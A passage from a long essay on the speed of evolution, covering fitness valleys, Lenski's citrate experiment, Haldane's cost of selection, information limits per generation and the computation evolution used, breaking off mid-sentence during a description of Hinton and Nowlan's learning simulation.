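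The experiment is a clean test of whether harmful mutations can help, but a poor guide to how often they help in nature, because digital organisms mutate very fast. *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, for example, used the same kind of program with 0.1 mutations per generation in a genome of 50 instructions. That is one mutation per 500 instructions, 200,000 times the rate per letter in the valley example. The speed of tunnelling rises with the square of the mutation rate.

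Covert and colleagues also ran populations without neutral mutations (those that leave fitness unchanged). These populations partly made up for the loss through harmful mutations that later mutations compensated for. In nature, neutral mutations are probably more important than these compensated harmful ones.

### Level ground

A neutral network is a set of genotypes that have the same fitness and are connected by single mutations. Selection doesn't oppose movement within the network, so a population can spread through it by drift. Different parts of the network have different neighbours.

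The genetic code provides an example. Three letters of DNA specify one amino acid, and both CTA and CTT specify leucine. No single mutation turns CTA into a code for phenylalanine. But CTA can mutate to CTT, which leaves the protein unchanged, and CTT can then mutate to TTT, which specifies phenylalanine. If phenylalanine would improve the protein, the silent change puts that improvement one mutation away.

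Weissman and colleagues calculated how much faster a population reaches the better design when the intermediate is neutral instead of harmful. The tunnelling formula fails for a neutral intermediate because it gives an infinite rate. Chance ends most neutral lines within a few generations, as it does harmful ones. But with the mutation rate and gain of the example, about one neutral line in 45,000 grows by luck to about 45,000 organisms and lasts about 45,000 generations, by which time it has probably produced a double mutant that survives. In a population of a million, the average wait is about 4.5 million generations, against 10 billion in the same model when the intermediate reduces fitness by 5%. Reductions below about 0.0045% have hardly any effect, so the intermediate does not have to be exactly neutral.

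The difference between harmful and neutral intermediates grows with their number. Each additional intermediate that lowers fitness by 5% multiplies the wait by 5 million, while each additional neutral one multiplies it by only about 47, provided the population numbers many millions. Making an intermediate twice as harmful only doubles the wait. A wide valley is therefore much harder to cross than a deep one, and the best route to a distant design is nearly level.

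### Waiting for citrate

The best-known case of a design that had to wait for other changes comes from Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with *E. coli*, which began in 1988 with twelve populations from the same ancestor. The bacteria live in a broth with a little glucose, which they eat, and much more citrate. *E. coli* normally cannot take up citrate when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to use it after 15 years, and none of the others had done so after 30 (Leon, D'Alton et al., 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*). The decisive mutation copied a piece of DNA, placing a spare copy of the gene for a citrate transporter beside a switch that is on when oxygen is present.

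Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, dated the ability to eat citrate to about generation 31,500. They wanted to know whether any of the bacteria could have evolved it at any time, with a tiny chance, or whether it depended on earlier mutations. The laboratory had regularly frozen samples, so they could thaw bacteria from different generations and let them evolve again. In three sets of replays, totaling about 3,200 cultures, citrate eaters arose 17 times, always from bacteria of generation 20,000 or later. They concluded that the lineage had by then acquired at least one mutation that made the ability easier to evolve.

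The replays show that earlier mutations mattered, but not that these mutations were harmful, so they don't make the citrate eaters an example of crossing a valley. A mutation could have spread because it helped the bacteria in some other way, and happened to prepare them for citrate. Leon and colleagues link the long wait to competition, and argue that the lineage had to keep its potential to evolve the ability to use citrate until that competition subsided.

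Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, argue that the ability to grow on citrate is less rare than Lenski's experiment makes it look. Their group had earlier selected *E. coli* directly for this ability and obtained 46 independent mutants, with the first necessary mutations appearing in as few as 12 generations. But Lenski's bacteria received fresh glucose every day, so they never had to live on citrate for long. The ability may therefore have taken so long to evolve partly because selection for it was weak, rather than because it was difficult to reach.

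Dependence on earlier mutations also occurs outside the citrate case. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* found that it was common in starving *E. coli*, even though separate populations acquired many of the same mutations.

### More directions, more peaks

The beetle has no way around its valley because the example has only two genes. A third gene might strengthen the hinge of the jaw, so that a long jaw works even with a thin muscle. If the stronger hinge does no harm, the population can acquire it first, then the long jaw and then the thick muscle, without ever losing fitness. A genome with billions of letters has many possible detours of this kind. People who train neural networks make a similar argument about networks with millions of parameters.

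But extra directions also create extra peaks. Suppose that fitness is random, so that even close neighbours have unrelated fitness. With n genes, each in two versions, a genotype has n neighbours, and it is fitter than all of them with probability 1/(n + 1). As n grows, peaks make up a smaller share of all genotypes, but their average number, 2ⁿ/(n + 1), rises very fast, reaching about 50,000 with 20 genes.

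We can also count the uphill routes. Suppose that a population differs from the fittest genotype at all n genes, and that its own genotype is fitter than a fraction x of all genotypes. It can make the n changes in n! orders, each of which passes through n − 1 intermediates. All of these must be fitter than the starting genotype, which has a probability of (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹, and they must come in rising order, which has a probability of 1/(n − 1)!. The expected number of usable orders is therefore

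n(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹

With 100 genes, a population that starts from the worst genotype has 100 usable orders of mutations on average. If it starts from a genotype that is fitter than 10% of the others, the average falls to 0.003. Longer routes with detours would add to these numbers, but many dimensions don't guarantee a way up. Real landscapes are not random, since similar genotypes tend to have similar fitness, and we can find out how much this helps only by measuring it.

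### A map with 514 peaks

*A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the largest such measurements. The researchers edited the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme the cell needs to make DNA and the target of the antibiotic trimethoprim. They varied nine DNA letters, which encode three neighbouring amino acids in the part of the enzyme that does the chemical work, giving 4⁹ = 262,144 possible versions. They grew the bacteria with trimethoprim and calculated each version's fitness from how common it was after selection, as *Efficient Searches in Protein Sequence Space Through AI-Driven Iterative Learning* describes.

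The landscape has 514 peaks. A random landscape of the same size would have about 9,400, since each version has 27 neighbours. But the two numbers are not strictly comparable, because most versions in the real landscape barely work. Only 17,774 versions, or 6.8%, were viable, according to *How far can you go?*, a review of such maps.

Despite the many peaks, populations could reach the highest ones along many paths on which every step raises fitness. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving bacteria can evade barriers to peak fitness* (2023) compares the high peaks to Mount Fuji rather than the Matterhorn, because their slopes are so wide that many genotypes start on them. The ecologist James O'Dwyer told the magazine that the highest peaks need not have attracted most genotypes, though here they seem to. The slopes of different peaks also overlap, so a population can reach any of several peaks from the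 same starting point, depending on which mutations arise first.

Neutral steps were probably common too. The 17,774 viable versions encode only 1,630 different proteins, about 11 versions per protein, and many changes between versions that encode the same protein should have little effect.

Other maps show similar results. *How far can you go?* also covers a study of the same enzyme by D'Costa and colleagues, who found many interactions between mutations but a single overall peak that evolution could reach from most starting points. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024), in *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape*, found the same combination of many peaks and easy navigation for TetR, a bacterial protein that switches genes off. This is good evidence against Wright's fear that many peaks must leave populations stranded on low ones. But Wagner also co-wrote the 2023 study, so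 the two results described as "navigable" come partly from the same laboratory.

Conclusions about brains are harder to draw from these maps. Papkou and colleagues measured one effect, growth in the presence of an antibiotic, and varied nine letters of a genome with more than four million. A brain's development depends on thousands of genes acting together. Many of them also work in other organs, so a mutation that improves neurons can do damage elsewhere, and valleys may be more common than within a single enzyme. The highest peak on the map is also only the best of 262,144 closely related versions of the enzyme. Better versions may exist that differ at other positions, and the map cannot show whether an uphill path leads to them.

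Populations of large-brained animals are also tiny compared with those of bacteria. If we treat 10,000 apes as an asexual population with the mutation rates and fitness losses of the valley example, they would need 500 billion generations to cross a valley that a trillion organisms would cross in 5,000. Our ancestors therefore had almost no chance of crossing any particular valley whose intermediate steps were harmful. How much this held back the evolution of the brain depends on how many uphill or level routes led to similar improvements, which nobody has mapped.

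## How much does it cost to wait a lifetime for each test?

Even when every step toward a better design improves fitness, a population adapts slowly, because an animal cannot copy a useful gene from its neighbour. The gene's carriers have to leave more young than the others, generation after generation, until the whole population has inherited it.

### A 3% advantage takes 768 generations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives a common estimate of how long this takes in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007):

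generations to fixation = 2 ln(N) / s

Here N is the population size, s is the selection coefficient and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula follows from the growth in the ratio of carriers to non-carriers. An advantage of 3% multiplies this ratio by 1.03 every generation. The ratio starts at about 1 to N, and the variant has practically taken over when the ratio reaches N to 1. The ratio therefore has to grow by a factor of N², which takes ln(N²)/s generations, or 2 ln(N)/s.

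A variant with a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. At 25 years per generation, that is about 19,000 years. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes get through that many generations in 11 days, or in 11 weeks at the antibiotic study's rate of ten generations a day.

Population size makes little difference, because only its logarithm enters the formula. Fixation takes 875 generations in a population of 500,000. The size of the advantage matters much more. Fixation takes 2,763 generations, or 69,000 years, for an advantage of 1% in a population of a million, which is Yudkowsky's figure for hunter-gatherer times.

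The formula slightly overstates the time. A new variant that escapes early loss usually does so because its first carriers happened to have many young, which gives it a head start. Allowing for this reduces the estimate from 768 generations to about 620.

The formula also leaves out the wait for the mutation to arise. In a population of a million, with the copying error rate of 10⁻⁸ used earlier, a particular mutation arises about once every 100 generations. Chance eliminates 94% of mutations with a 3% advantage, so one that survives arises about once every 1,700 generations. It then takes another 920 generations to spread.

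### A gene that needs another gene

Many improvements depend on other improvements. In Yudkowsky's example, gene A is useful alone, while gene B gives a 5% advantage only to organisms that have A.

While only 1% of the population has A, a copy of B occurs alongside A one time in a hundred, so its average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. That chance rises to about 5% when half the population has A, and to 10% when everyone does. Most copies of B that arise early are therefore lost, and B usually doesn't spread until A is common.

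Yudkowsky allows a thousand generations for each new variant to spread through the population, and concludes that a complex adaptation takes several million years. At 25 years per generation, a hundred such steps, one after another, would take 2.5 million years. This is probably an overestimate, because the next variant does not have to wait for the previous one to reach everyone. A variant spends about half its time getting from one copy to half the population, and the next can start to spread around then. Overlapping the steps this way would roughly halve the total.

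Genes that don't depend on one another don't have to spread one after another. In a sexual species, a hundred unrelated improvements could spread in the time that one takes. In an asexual species they mostly compete, because two good mutations that arise in different organisms can't come together. In the 1950s, Haldane raised the separate question of whether even a sexual species can sustain the spread of many genes at once.

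### Haldane's count of deaths

Haldane's 1957 paper *The Cost of Natural Selection*, included in his *Selected Genetic Papers* (1990), starts from the peppered moth. Smoke in industrial England had killed the pale lichens on tree trunks, so birds easily found the pale moths, and a gene for dark wings spread. Observations had shown that the share of conspicuous moths could halve in a single day. Haldane reasoned that if selection had been as strong on ten other independent traits at the same time, only about one in 1,024 of the original type would have survived, and the species would presumably have died out. It could have survived the same ten episodes of selection if they had happened in different centuries.

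He then calculated how many deaths one gene replacement requires. Suppose that a fraction q of the population has the old version of a gene, and that its carriers survive slightly less often, by a fraction k. Selection kills a fraction kq of the population each generation, while q itself falls by kq(1 − q). Dividing one by the other removes k, so the strength of selection affects how quickly the deaths come but not how many there are. For an organism with one copy of each gene, the total is

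D = −ln(p₀)

where p₀ is the starting frequency of the new version and D is the number of selective deaths, counted in multiples of the population size. If the new version starts at one in 10,000, D is 9.2. Most animals have two copies of each gene, which raises the cost, especially when one copy of the old version is enough to hide the new one. Haldane put the usual range at 10 to 100 and took 30 as his average.

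A species that replaces one gene every n generations therefore loses about 30/n of its reproductive capacity, as long as that fraction is small. At one replacement every 300 generations, the rate Haldane considered realistic, the loss is 10%. One every 43 generations would halve the capacity, and one every 7.5 would leave 2%. At Haldane's rate, two species that differ in 1,000 genes need at least 300,000 generations to diverge. He thought this agreed well with fossils, which suggested that a new mammal species takes about 500,000 years to form. For our own ancestors, one gene per 300 generations would mean one per 7,500 years, or roughly 900 in the seven million years since they split from the ancestors of chimpanzees.

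This limit, often called Haldane's dilemma, is much weaker than it looks. Haldane himself noted that most young die anyway in a crowded habitat, so selective deaths can replace deaths from hunger or disease instead of adding to them, and a moderate loss of reproductive capacity hardly changes the number of adults. He thought the loss would matter at the edges of a species' range, where cold or drought keeps numbers down and the species needs all its young. Kimura and Crow recount another objection in *Natural selection and gene substitution*. The mathematician William Feller argued that the cost of selection may be much lower than Haldane calculated, because Haldane neglected the changes in population size that selection causes.

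Haldane's cost also compares the average organism with an ideal one that has the best version of every gene, and such an organism may not exist. Suppose 100 genes are each halfway through replacement, and each new version gives a 1% advantage. The average organism has 50 of the new versions. An organism with all 100 would have 64% more young than average, and Haldane's method bases the cost on that gap. But in a population of 10,000, the best organism probably has about 69, so it needs to have only about 21% more young than average. One death can also remove the old versions of many genes, so it can count toward many replacements.

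Genes also changed faster than Haldane's figure seems to allow. Comparisons of proteins in the 1960s suggested that a mammal lineage replaces about one DNA letter every two years. That is more than a hundred times Haldane's rate, even for a mammal that breeds at the age of one. The usual explanation is that most of these replacements are neutral or nearly neutral and spread by drift, without the deaths that selection requires. TalkOrigins' *Claim CB121*, which answers a creationist use of Haldane's figure, gives this explanation for the differences between humans and other apes. It adds that genes close to a selected gene on the same DNA molecule can spread along with it, requiring no additional deaths, and that the differences accumulated in both lineages.

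Haldane's formula for the rate also omits the supply of mutations, which limits adaptation in small populations before deaths do. The biologist Nunney, who re-examined Haldane's argument, recommends linking small, isolated populations of threatened species, because the combined population could adapt when the separate ones could not. Haldane ended his paper by predicting that his conclusions would probably need drastic revision.

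### Bits per generation

Counting genes treats every replacement as equal. The bit, from information theory, is a more general measure. One bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. A DNA letter is one of four, so it can hold two bits.

In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura connected Haldane's deaths to bits. A gene version that makes up one ten-thousandth of a population would take over by luck once in 10,000 trials. If selection makes it take over every time, the species has gained log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits. Haldane's simplest formula puts the cost at 9.2 deaths per member of the population. The ratio of the two numbers is always 1.44, whatever the starting frequency, so the speed at which a species gains information is proportional to what it pays in deaths. If selection removes a fraction L of each generation, this gives

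bits per generation ≤ log₂(1 / (1 − L))

Removing 10% of the young gives at most 0.15 bits of information, and removing half gives one bit. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) applies the same argument to large families. When two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection has chosen one child in eight, which gives three bits if survival depends only on genes. Accidents and infections kill many young regardless of their genes, so the true figure is lower, and Yudkowsky put the limit for mammals at about one bit per generation.

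Worden reached a similar limit in 1995 for the phenotype, an organism's traits as opposed to its genes. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* gives his figure for mammals as on the order of one bit per generation. A single organ gets much less, because only the selection that acts on that organ can improve it. If the brain gained a tenth of a bit per generation over the last seven million years, it would have gained about 28,000 bits, or 3.5 kilobytes, which is about the size of a two-page letter stored on a computer.

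Sex can make a great difference to these numbers. The physicist David MacKay showed this with a simple model, which he included in a 2003 textbook. Each organism has G genes that are either right or wrong, and its fitness rises with the number that are right. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. If organisms reproduce without sex, so that all new variation comes from mutation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. With sex, the parents' genes are reshuffled in every child, and the number of right genes rises each generation by about

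0.62 × √(G × f × (1 − f))

where f is the fraction already right. With a million genes, half of them right, organisms differ from the average by about 500 right genes. Selection keeps the better half, and reshuffling then restores most of the variation. The gain is about 310 right genes in one generation. The population gets all million right in about 2,500 generations, while one bit per generation would take a million.

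MacKay's model is a favourable case. Every right gene helps regardless of the others, so there are no valleys like the beetle's. Selection also ranks the organisms without error. If inheritance explained only a tenth of the variation in the number of surviving young, the gain would fall to about a third. Both versions of every gene are present from the start, so selection mostly sorts existing variation. When that runs out, progress depends on new mutations again. Even so, the model shows that one bit per generation is not a general law.

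Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measure information by how repeatable selection makes evolution. If we could rerun a species' history many times, with selection and without it, selection would concentrate the outcomes on fewer genotypes. If it always put the same letter at n positions where chance would have put any of the four, it has stored 2n bits. The gain per generation is then at most

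k × N × C

where N is the population size and k is 1 without sex and 2 if both parents of each child are subject to selection. C measures how unequally organisms can expect to reproduce. For weak selection it equals the variance in relative fitness divided by 1.39. If fitness typically differs from the average by 10%, the variance is 0.01 and C is 0.0072. A sexual population of 10,000 could then gain up to 144 bits per generation, while the older limits allowed it 0.0072.

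The factor N comes from treating each of the N births in a generation as a separate draw, with selection slightly changing the odds of which parent each draw picks. When a variant's fate depends mostly on luck, these small changes alter its chance of fixation while adding little to C. Strong selection is less efficient because much of it only speeds the spread of a variant that was already winning. In the extreme case, only carriers of the new version reproduce and it takes over in one generation, so the gain is one bit per unit of C instead of up to N bits. Hledík and colleagues explain that Kimura and Worden got much tighter limits because they assumed that chance plays no part.

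In one simulation, 40 organisms each had 1,000 genes, and the better version of each gene raised fitness by 1%. Selection only slightly changed how common each version was, storing about 0.088 bits per gene. Across all 1,000 genes, that added up to 88 bits, even though the organisms' fitness hardly varied.

The limits differ enormously even for the same population. The table is for 10,000 organisms, each with a million genes, half of them right, under selection that keeps the fitter half of the young.

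| Limit | Main assumption | Bits per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura | chance plays no part | 1 |
| MacKay, without sex | variation comes only from mutation | about 1 |
| MacKay, with sex | each gene's effect is independent of the others | about 310 |
| Hledík and colleagues, without sex | none about how genes interact | at most 10,000 |
| Hledík and colleagues, with sex | none about how genes interact | at most 20,000 |

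MacKay counts right genes, while Hledík and colleagues count bits of information. A gene that goes from even odds to certainly right adds half a right gene on average but stores a full bit, so going from half right to all right adds 500,000 right genes but a million bits. Their limit is an upper bound that strong selection does not come near, so it is far above what either of MacKay's populations achieves. They calculate that a population of 10,000 with a C of about 0.03 could in theory gain 600 million bits in a million generations, a tenth of what the human genome can hold. But they think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changes in the environment could have reversed earlier gains.

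Selection also has to preserve old information against new mutations. Yudkowsky argued that mammals can maintain at most 10⁸ meaningful DNA letters, or 25 megabytes, but reported in an addendum that his own simulation of a sexual population did not match this result. Wei Dai, who rewrote the program, found that the amount selection can maintain is proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate. Hledík and colleagues give a formula with the same relationship for populations where mutations are frequent. So the low figures for both gaining and keeping information seem to hold mainly for asexual species or strong selection.

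### Elapsed time and computation

A reader of *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* objected that 768 rounds of testing for a 3% improvement could be worthwhile if each round used few enough resources. A test takes both time and computation. Evolution's long generations make its tests slow, but whether each generation also uses a lot of computation depends on the size of the brain and on how many animals live at once.

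A human brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 25 years performs about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. This computation affects natural selection only through the number of surviving children, which is mostly luck. Suppose a variant gives a 3% advantage, and the number of surviving children who inherit it from each carrier follows a Poisson distribution with an average close to one. An observer would need to count these children for about 4,400 carriers to detect the advantage at two standard errors. The brains of those carriers would have performed 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

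Testing many organisms at once saves time but not computation. If 10,000 people live at the same time, they produce 10,000 scores in 25 years. If they lived one after another, it would take 250,000 years, but their brains would perform the same 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The same is true of the search for a new mutation. With an error rate of 10⁻⁸ and an advantage of 3%, it takes about 1.7 billion births on average to produce a mutation that escapes early loss. A population of a million needs 42,000 years to reach that many births, and a population of 100 million needs only 420. In both cases, their brains perform about 1.3 × 10³³ FLOP in total.

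Once the mutation has appeared, a larger population slows its spread and uses more lives. The variant needs 768 generations to spread through 100,000 people and 875 to spread through 500,000, which is 14% more time and almost six times as many lives. Not all of these lives are wasted, because they also test every other variant that is spreading at the time.

Dividing the limit of Hledík and colleagues by the number of organisms, N, gives a maximum of k × C bits per life. In their example of 600 million bits, that is 0.06 bits, or more than 10²⁵ FLOP per bit for organisms with human brains. A larger population can gain more bits per generation, but the maximum per life stays the same. Hledík and colleagues note that the equivalent of N in breeding and in genetic algorithms, which are programs that imitate natural selection, is the number of plants, animals or candidate solutions that someone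 has to evaluate.

### Most of the computation was in worms

Each human life takes a lot of computation to test, but human lives account for almost none of evolution's total. Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP treats the average ancestor as a nematode, as Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) note in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, so tiny animals account for practically all of it. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and at 25 years each their brains performed about 8 × 10³⁴ FLOP, less than a millionth of Cotra's figure.

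Worms also have short generations. The laboratory nematode *C. elegans* grows from egg to adult in three or four days. In that time its nervous system performs about 3 × 10⁹ FLOP, at Cotra's rate of 10,000 per second. A phone can do that in well under a second, and a human test uses more than 10¹⁴ times as much computation. If all the animals in Cotra's count had lived like *C. elegans*, 10⁴¹ FLOP would have been enough for about 3 × 10³¹ tests, in some 30 billion successive generations. Many wild nematodes breed more slowly, but even a generation of several months would be much shorter than a human one.

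Including insects may change the total but hardly changes the conclusion. Cotra's rate for a nematode is roughly one FLOP per second for each connection between nerve cells. A fruit fly has some 50 million connections, and a common estimate puts the number of living insects at 10¹⁹. At Cotra's rate, if every insect had as many connections as a fruit fly, they would together perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP per second, 50 times Cotra's figure for nematodes. But a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in about ten days, and most other insects breed at least once a year.

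Long generations therefore cannot explain why evolution used so much computation. If we removed every animal that takes more than a few years to breed, Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ would barely change. Most of the total comes from an enormous number of tests that each took little computation and gave selection very little information, many of them in lineages that never came close to evolving a large brain.

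Long generations help explain why the last stage took so many years. The seven million years since our lineage separated from that of chimpanzees contain about 280,000 generations of 25 years. That is enough for about 365 successive replacements that each take 768 generations, though many more could overlap.

Suppose an engineer instead tried to evolve human-sized artificial brains from the start and gave each one the equivalent of a 25-year life. Each test would use 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough for about 10¹⁷ tests, a million times the number of people who have ever lived. Shortening each test would reduce the total computation almost in proportion, which it would not have done for evolution as a whole.

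## What does evolution lose by never looking ahead or going back?

In our species, natural selection would need a million years or more to add a hundred interdependent parts one after another. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky contrasts this with a human programmer, who can design a mechanism with that many interdependent parts in an afternoon. Part of the difference comes from the programmer's ability to test a part in seconds, and the rest comes from several separate abilities that we usually lump together as foresight.

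### What the programmer can do

An engineer designing the snail-cracking beetle would start with the goal, calculate the force needed to break a shell, and then work out what jaw and muscle the beetle needs. Evolution starts from the beetles that are alive and has no such goal. The snails don't influence which mutations arise.

The engineer would also change the jaw and the muscle together. Two mutations can arise in the same egg by chance, but if each has a probability of 10⁻⁸, a population of a million produces an egg with both about once in 10 billion generations. For a hundred specific mutations, the probability per egg is 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. People can even make one part before they have designed the others it will work with. A programmer often writes code that does nothing useful until the rest of the program exists, whereas selection removes a part that has drawbacks and does not yet help.

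The engineer could test a model of the jaw, on paper or in a computer, before building a beetle. One failed test might show that the muscle was too weak. Selection can test a jaw only in a real beetle, and the beetle's death does not show which of its genes was at fault.

An engineer would write down that a long jaw with a thin muscle fails, but evolution keeps no record of the designs it discards, so it tests them again. If a harmful mutation arises once every 100 generations, selection will remove it about 10,000 times in a million generations. Some of this repetition is useful, because a once harmful mutation may help after conditions change. Species also can't copy each other's improvements, such as a better snake venom, the way programmers can reuse code posted online. Bacteria are the main exception, since they pass genes to one another, sometimes between species.

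If the new beetle turned out badly, the engineer could start again from nothing or go back to the old design, much as people who train neural networks return to a saved checkpoint. Evolution can continue only from organisms that are still alive.

The comparison is somewhat generous to the programmer, whose afternoon's work depends on years of training and on tools that other people wrote. Few programs work the first time, and Yudkowsky admits that he cannot fully explain how people do such work. He also mentions that freely rotating wheels have evolved only three times, and the two he names, the bacterial flagellum and an enzyme called ATP synthase, are molecular machines. The rarity of wheels is weak evidence about foresight, because a wheel on an animal would need blood and nerves to cross a rotating joint and would help only on fairly flat ground. A designer who had to use flesh might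 not choose wheels either.

### Working without a target

Evolution's lack of a goal is partly an advantage, as the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli argued in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* (1999). He asked why genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection, had achieved so little in engineering compared with evolution in nature. His answer was that the conditions that make adaptation work so well in the wild are missing from the engineer's studio.

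One such condition is the freedom to produce anything that works. The cheetah's ancestors became faster, but they could also have left more offspring by becoming stealthier or using less energy. We call speed the goal only because we have seen the result. An engineer's client asks for a particular thing in advance, which rules out most of the good designs a search might otherwise have found. Breeders limit evolution in the same way when they select only for speed.

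Toffoli gives the example of designing a camera with a genetic algorithm, which needs a scoring rule to rate each candidate. A rule that rewards only a working camera can't guide the search, because every early candidate scores zero. The rule therefore has to reward useful intermediate stages in a sensible order and reject things that merely look like cameras. To write such a rule, the engineer has to know what a camera looks like and how to build one, which is the knowledge the genetic algorithm was supposed to make unnecessary. Toffoli accepts that a single part such as a lens can evolve under a simple rule, as in Nilsson and Pelger's model of the eye. His objection concerns machines whose parts all have to work together, as a camera's lens, shutter, film transport and light-tight box do.

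Nature's scoring rule also changes as organisms evolve, whereas an engineer's target is fixed by the contract. When a tree grows taller than its neighbours and gets more light, its descendants spread, and soon a tree has to be taller still to gain anything. Toffoli thinks that such races may account for most evolutionary change. A slow change in climate requires little adaptation, a sudden one causes extinction, and one that swings back and forth leaves a species close to where it started. When members of a species compete with each other, the species sets its own pace of change and so can keep up.

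Toffoli reasons from examples and doesn't measure how fast either kind of search is. His argument is also limited because an open-ended race can run in a direction that nobody wants, as with the peacock's tail. But it changes what we can infer from evolution's successes. The fact that natural selection produced a cheetah doesn't show that it could have done so if a cheetah had been the goal from the start.

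### Why the old design is hard to recover

The Belgian biologist Louis Dollo stated in 1905 that an organism never returns to its former state. Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton (2009), in *An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution*, tested this idea on a single protein. The glucocorticoid receptor switches genes on when the stress hormone cortisol binds to it. In the last common ancestor of sharks and bony fish, the ancestral receptor responded only weakly to cortisol and more strongly to two other hormones, aldosterone and DOC. Over the next 40 million years, the receptor stopped responding to those two.

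The researchers inferred the sequences of both ancient proteins from living animals' genes and made the proteins in the laboratory. The two versions differ by 37 amino acids, and seven of these changes account for the switch to cortisol. When the researchers introduced all seven into the older protein, it became specific to cortisol. When they reversed the same seven in the newer protein, it responded to no hormone, even at very high doses.

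Five later changes had blocked a return to the ancestral function. One of the seven mutations had moved a helix, a coiled section of the protein, along the edge of the pocket where the hormone sits. The later changes suited the helix's new position. At position 107, for example, a bulky amino acid replaced a small one, and it would collide with other parts of the protein if the helix moved back. When Bridgham and colleagues reversed these five changes as well, the protein responded to all three hormones, though slightly less sensitively than the ancestor.

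Twelve reversals are enough to restore the old design, so it is still close in Maynard Smith's space of proteins, but selection for the old function would not lead there. Reversing the five later changes first does not improve the response to aldosterone or DOC, and in most combinations it makes the receptor worse. Reversing the helix mutation first destroys the receptor. Thornton told The New York Times (2009) that the later mutations "burn the bridge that evolution just crossed".

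This result is easy to overstate. In a letter published by the science writer Carl Zimmer in *The Blind Locksmith Continued* (2009), Thornton explained that some routes back pass only through neutral or beneficial steps, so drift could take the protein along them, though this is unlikely. He added that if selection favoured a response to aldosterone again, the receptor might regain that function through entirely different mutations, without returning to its old form.

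A laboratory experiment on another enzyme supports this distinction. Researchers evolved the enzyme from one activity to another and then back. According to *Reverse evolution leads to genotypic incompatibility despite functional and active site convergence*, the enzyme regained its old activity mostly through new mutations. Ten reversals of earlier mutations would have helped at the start of the return, but nine of them no longer helped once the new mutations were in place.

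Simple changes are easier to undo. Bridgham and colleagues expect traits that depend on one gene, or on several genes that act independently, to reverse readily. Pale peppered moths, for example, became common again after Britain cleaned its air, because the gene version for pale wings had never disappeared. Dormant seeds and eggs can also bring old genotypes back after decades.

A spare copy of a gene can also preserve an old function. Vertebrates kept the old response to aldosterone because a sister receptor retained it. But nothing preserves a discarded design merely because it might be useful later. Bridgham, Keay and colleagues (2014), in *Vestigialization of an Allosteric Switch*, studied a mollusc receptor that no longer responds to hormones. Traces of its old hormone switch have lasted for more than 500 million years, but they have decayed, which makes the old function harder to regain.

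### Many lineages and a few disasters

Evolution cannot restart a lineage, but millions of lineages evolve in parallel. If each independently has probability p of evolving some improvement, the probability that at least one of K lineages does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. In Lenski's experiment, one of twelve populations evolved the ability to eat citrate. If each had a one in twelve chance, there was a 65% chance that at least one would succeed.

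An engineer who ran twelve searches would copy the best design and drop the other eleven. In nature, the best design spreads only if its descendants displace the others, which may not happen if they live in different places or eat different food. Vertebrates could not have copied the octopus's retina, for example, even if it is the better design. Separate lineages have occasionally merged, which is the closest evolution comes to combining the results of separate searches. The cells of animals and plants descend from a partnership between different microbes. Toffoli points out that the partners had already evolved to do their own jobs well, so the combination needed only adjustment. But such mergers are rare, and nothing directs them towards a useful result.

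Related lineages also don't restart the search. All vertebrates inherit the backward retina, so a thousand more vertebrate species would add a thousand more searches from the same starting point. A restart would have to begin before the change that caused the problem.

Mass extinctions come closer to restarts because they remove established competitors. For a time, poorly adapted newcomers no longer have to beat species that have had 100 million years to improve. The extinction 66 million years ago killed every dinosaur except some birds, and over the following millions of years mammals, most of which had been small, produced whales, bats and large grazers. But a mammal that takes over a dinosaur's way of life still starts from a mammal's body, not from an earlier common ancestor. Which species die also doesn't depend on how much they could still improve. An engineer who restarts a search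 loses only the work done since the last saved copy, while an extinction can destroy the results of a hundred million years of evolution that exist nowhere else. Extinctions are therefore a poor substitute for going back, although independent lineages are a good substitute for running a search many times.

### How learning can guide evolution

Some biologists and computer scientists argue that evolution gets some of the benefits of foresight indirectly, because it produces animals that learn. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning could lead evolution towards useful traits even if no animal passes on what it has learned. An animal that can learn a useful behaviour survives, and its descendants may gradually evolve to do it by instinct. Biologists now call this the Baldwin effect.

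*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) describes a short simulation of an organism whose neural network has 20 possible connections. The network is useful only if all 20 are set correctly, so 19 correct connections are worth no more than none. Each connection can be present or absent, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible networks. Hinton and Nowlan compared the search for the right one to looking for a needle in a haystack.

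Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three versions. Version 1 sets the connection correctly, version 0 sets it wrongly, and version ? leaves it to learning. An organism learns by repeatedly setting all its ? connections at random, and it stops if it recognises that it has found the right network. There are 1,000 organisms, each with up to 1,000 trials. At the start, a quarter of the genes are 1, a quarter are 0 and half are ?.

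An organism with even one 0 can never succeed. The probability of having none is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, so about three of the first thousand organisms have a chance. Together they have roughly a 40% chance that at least one finds the right network in the first generation. An organism's fitness is

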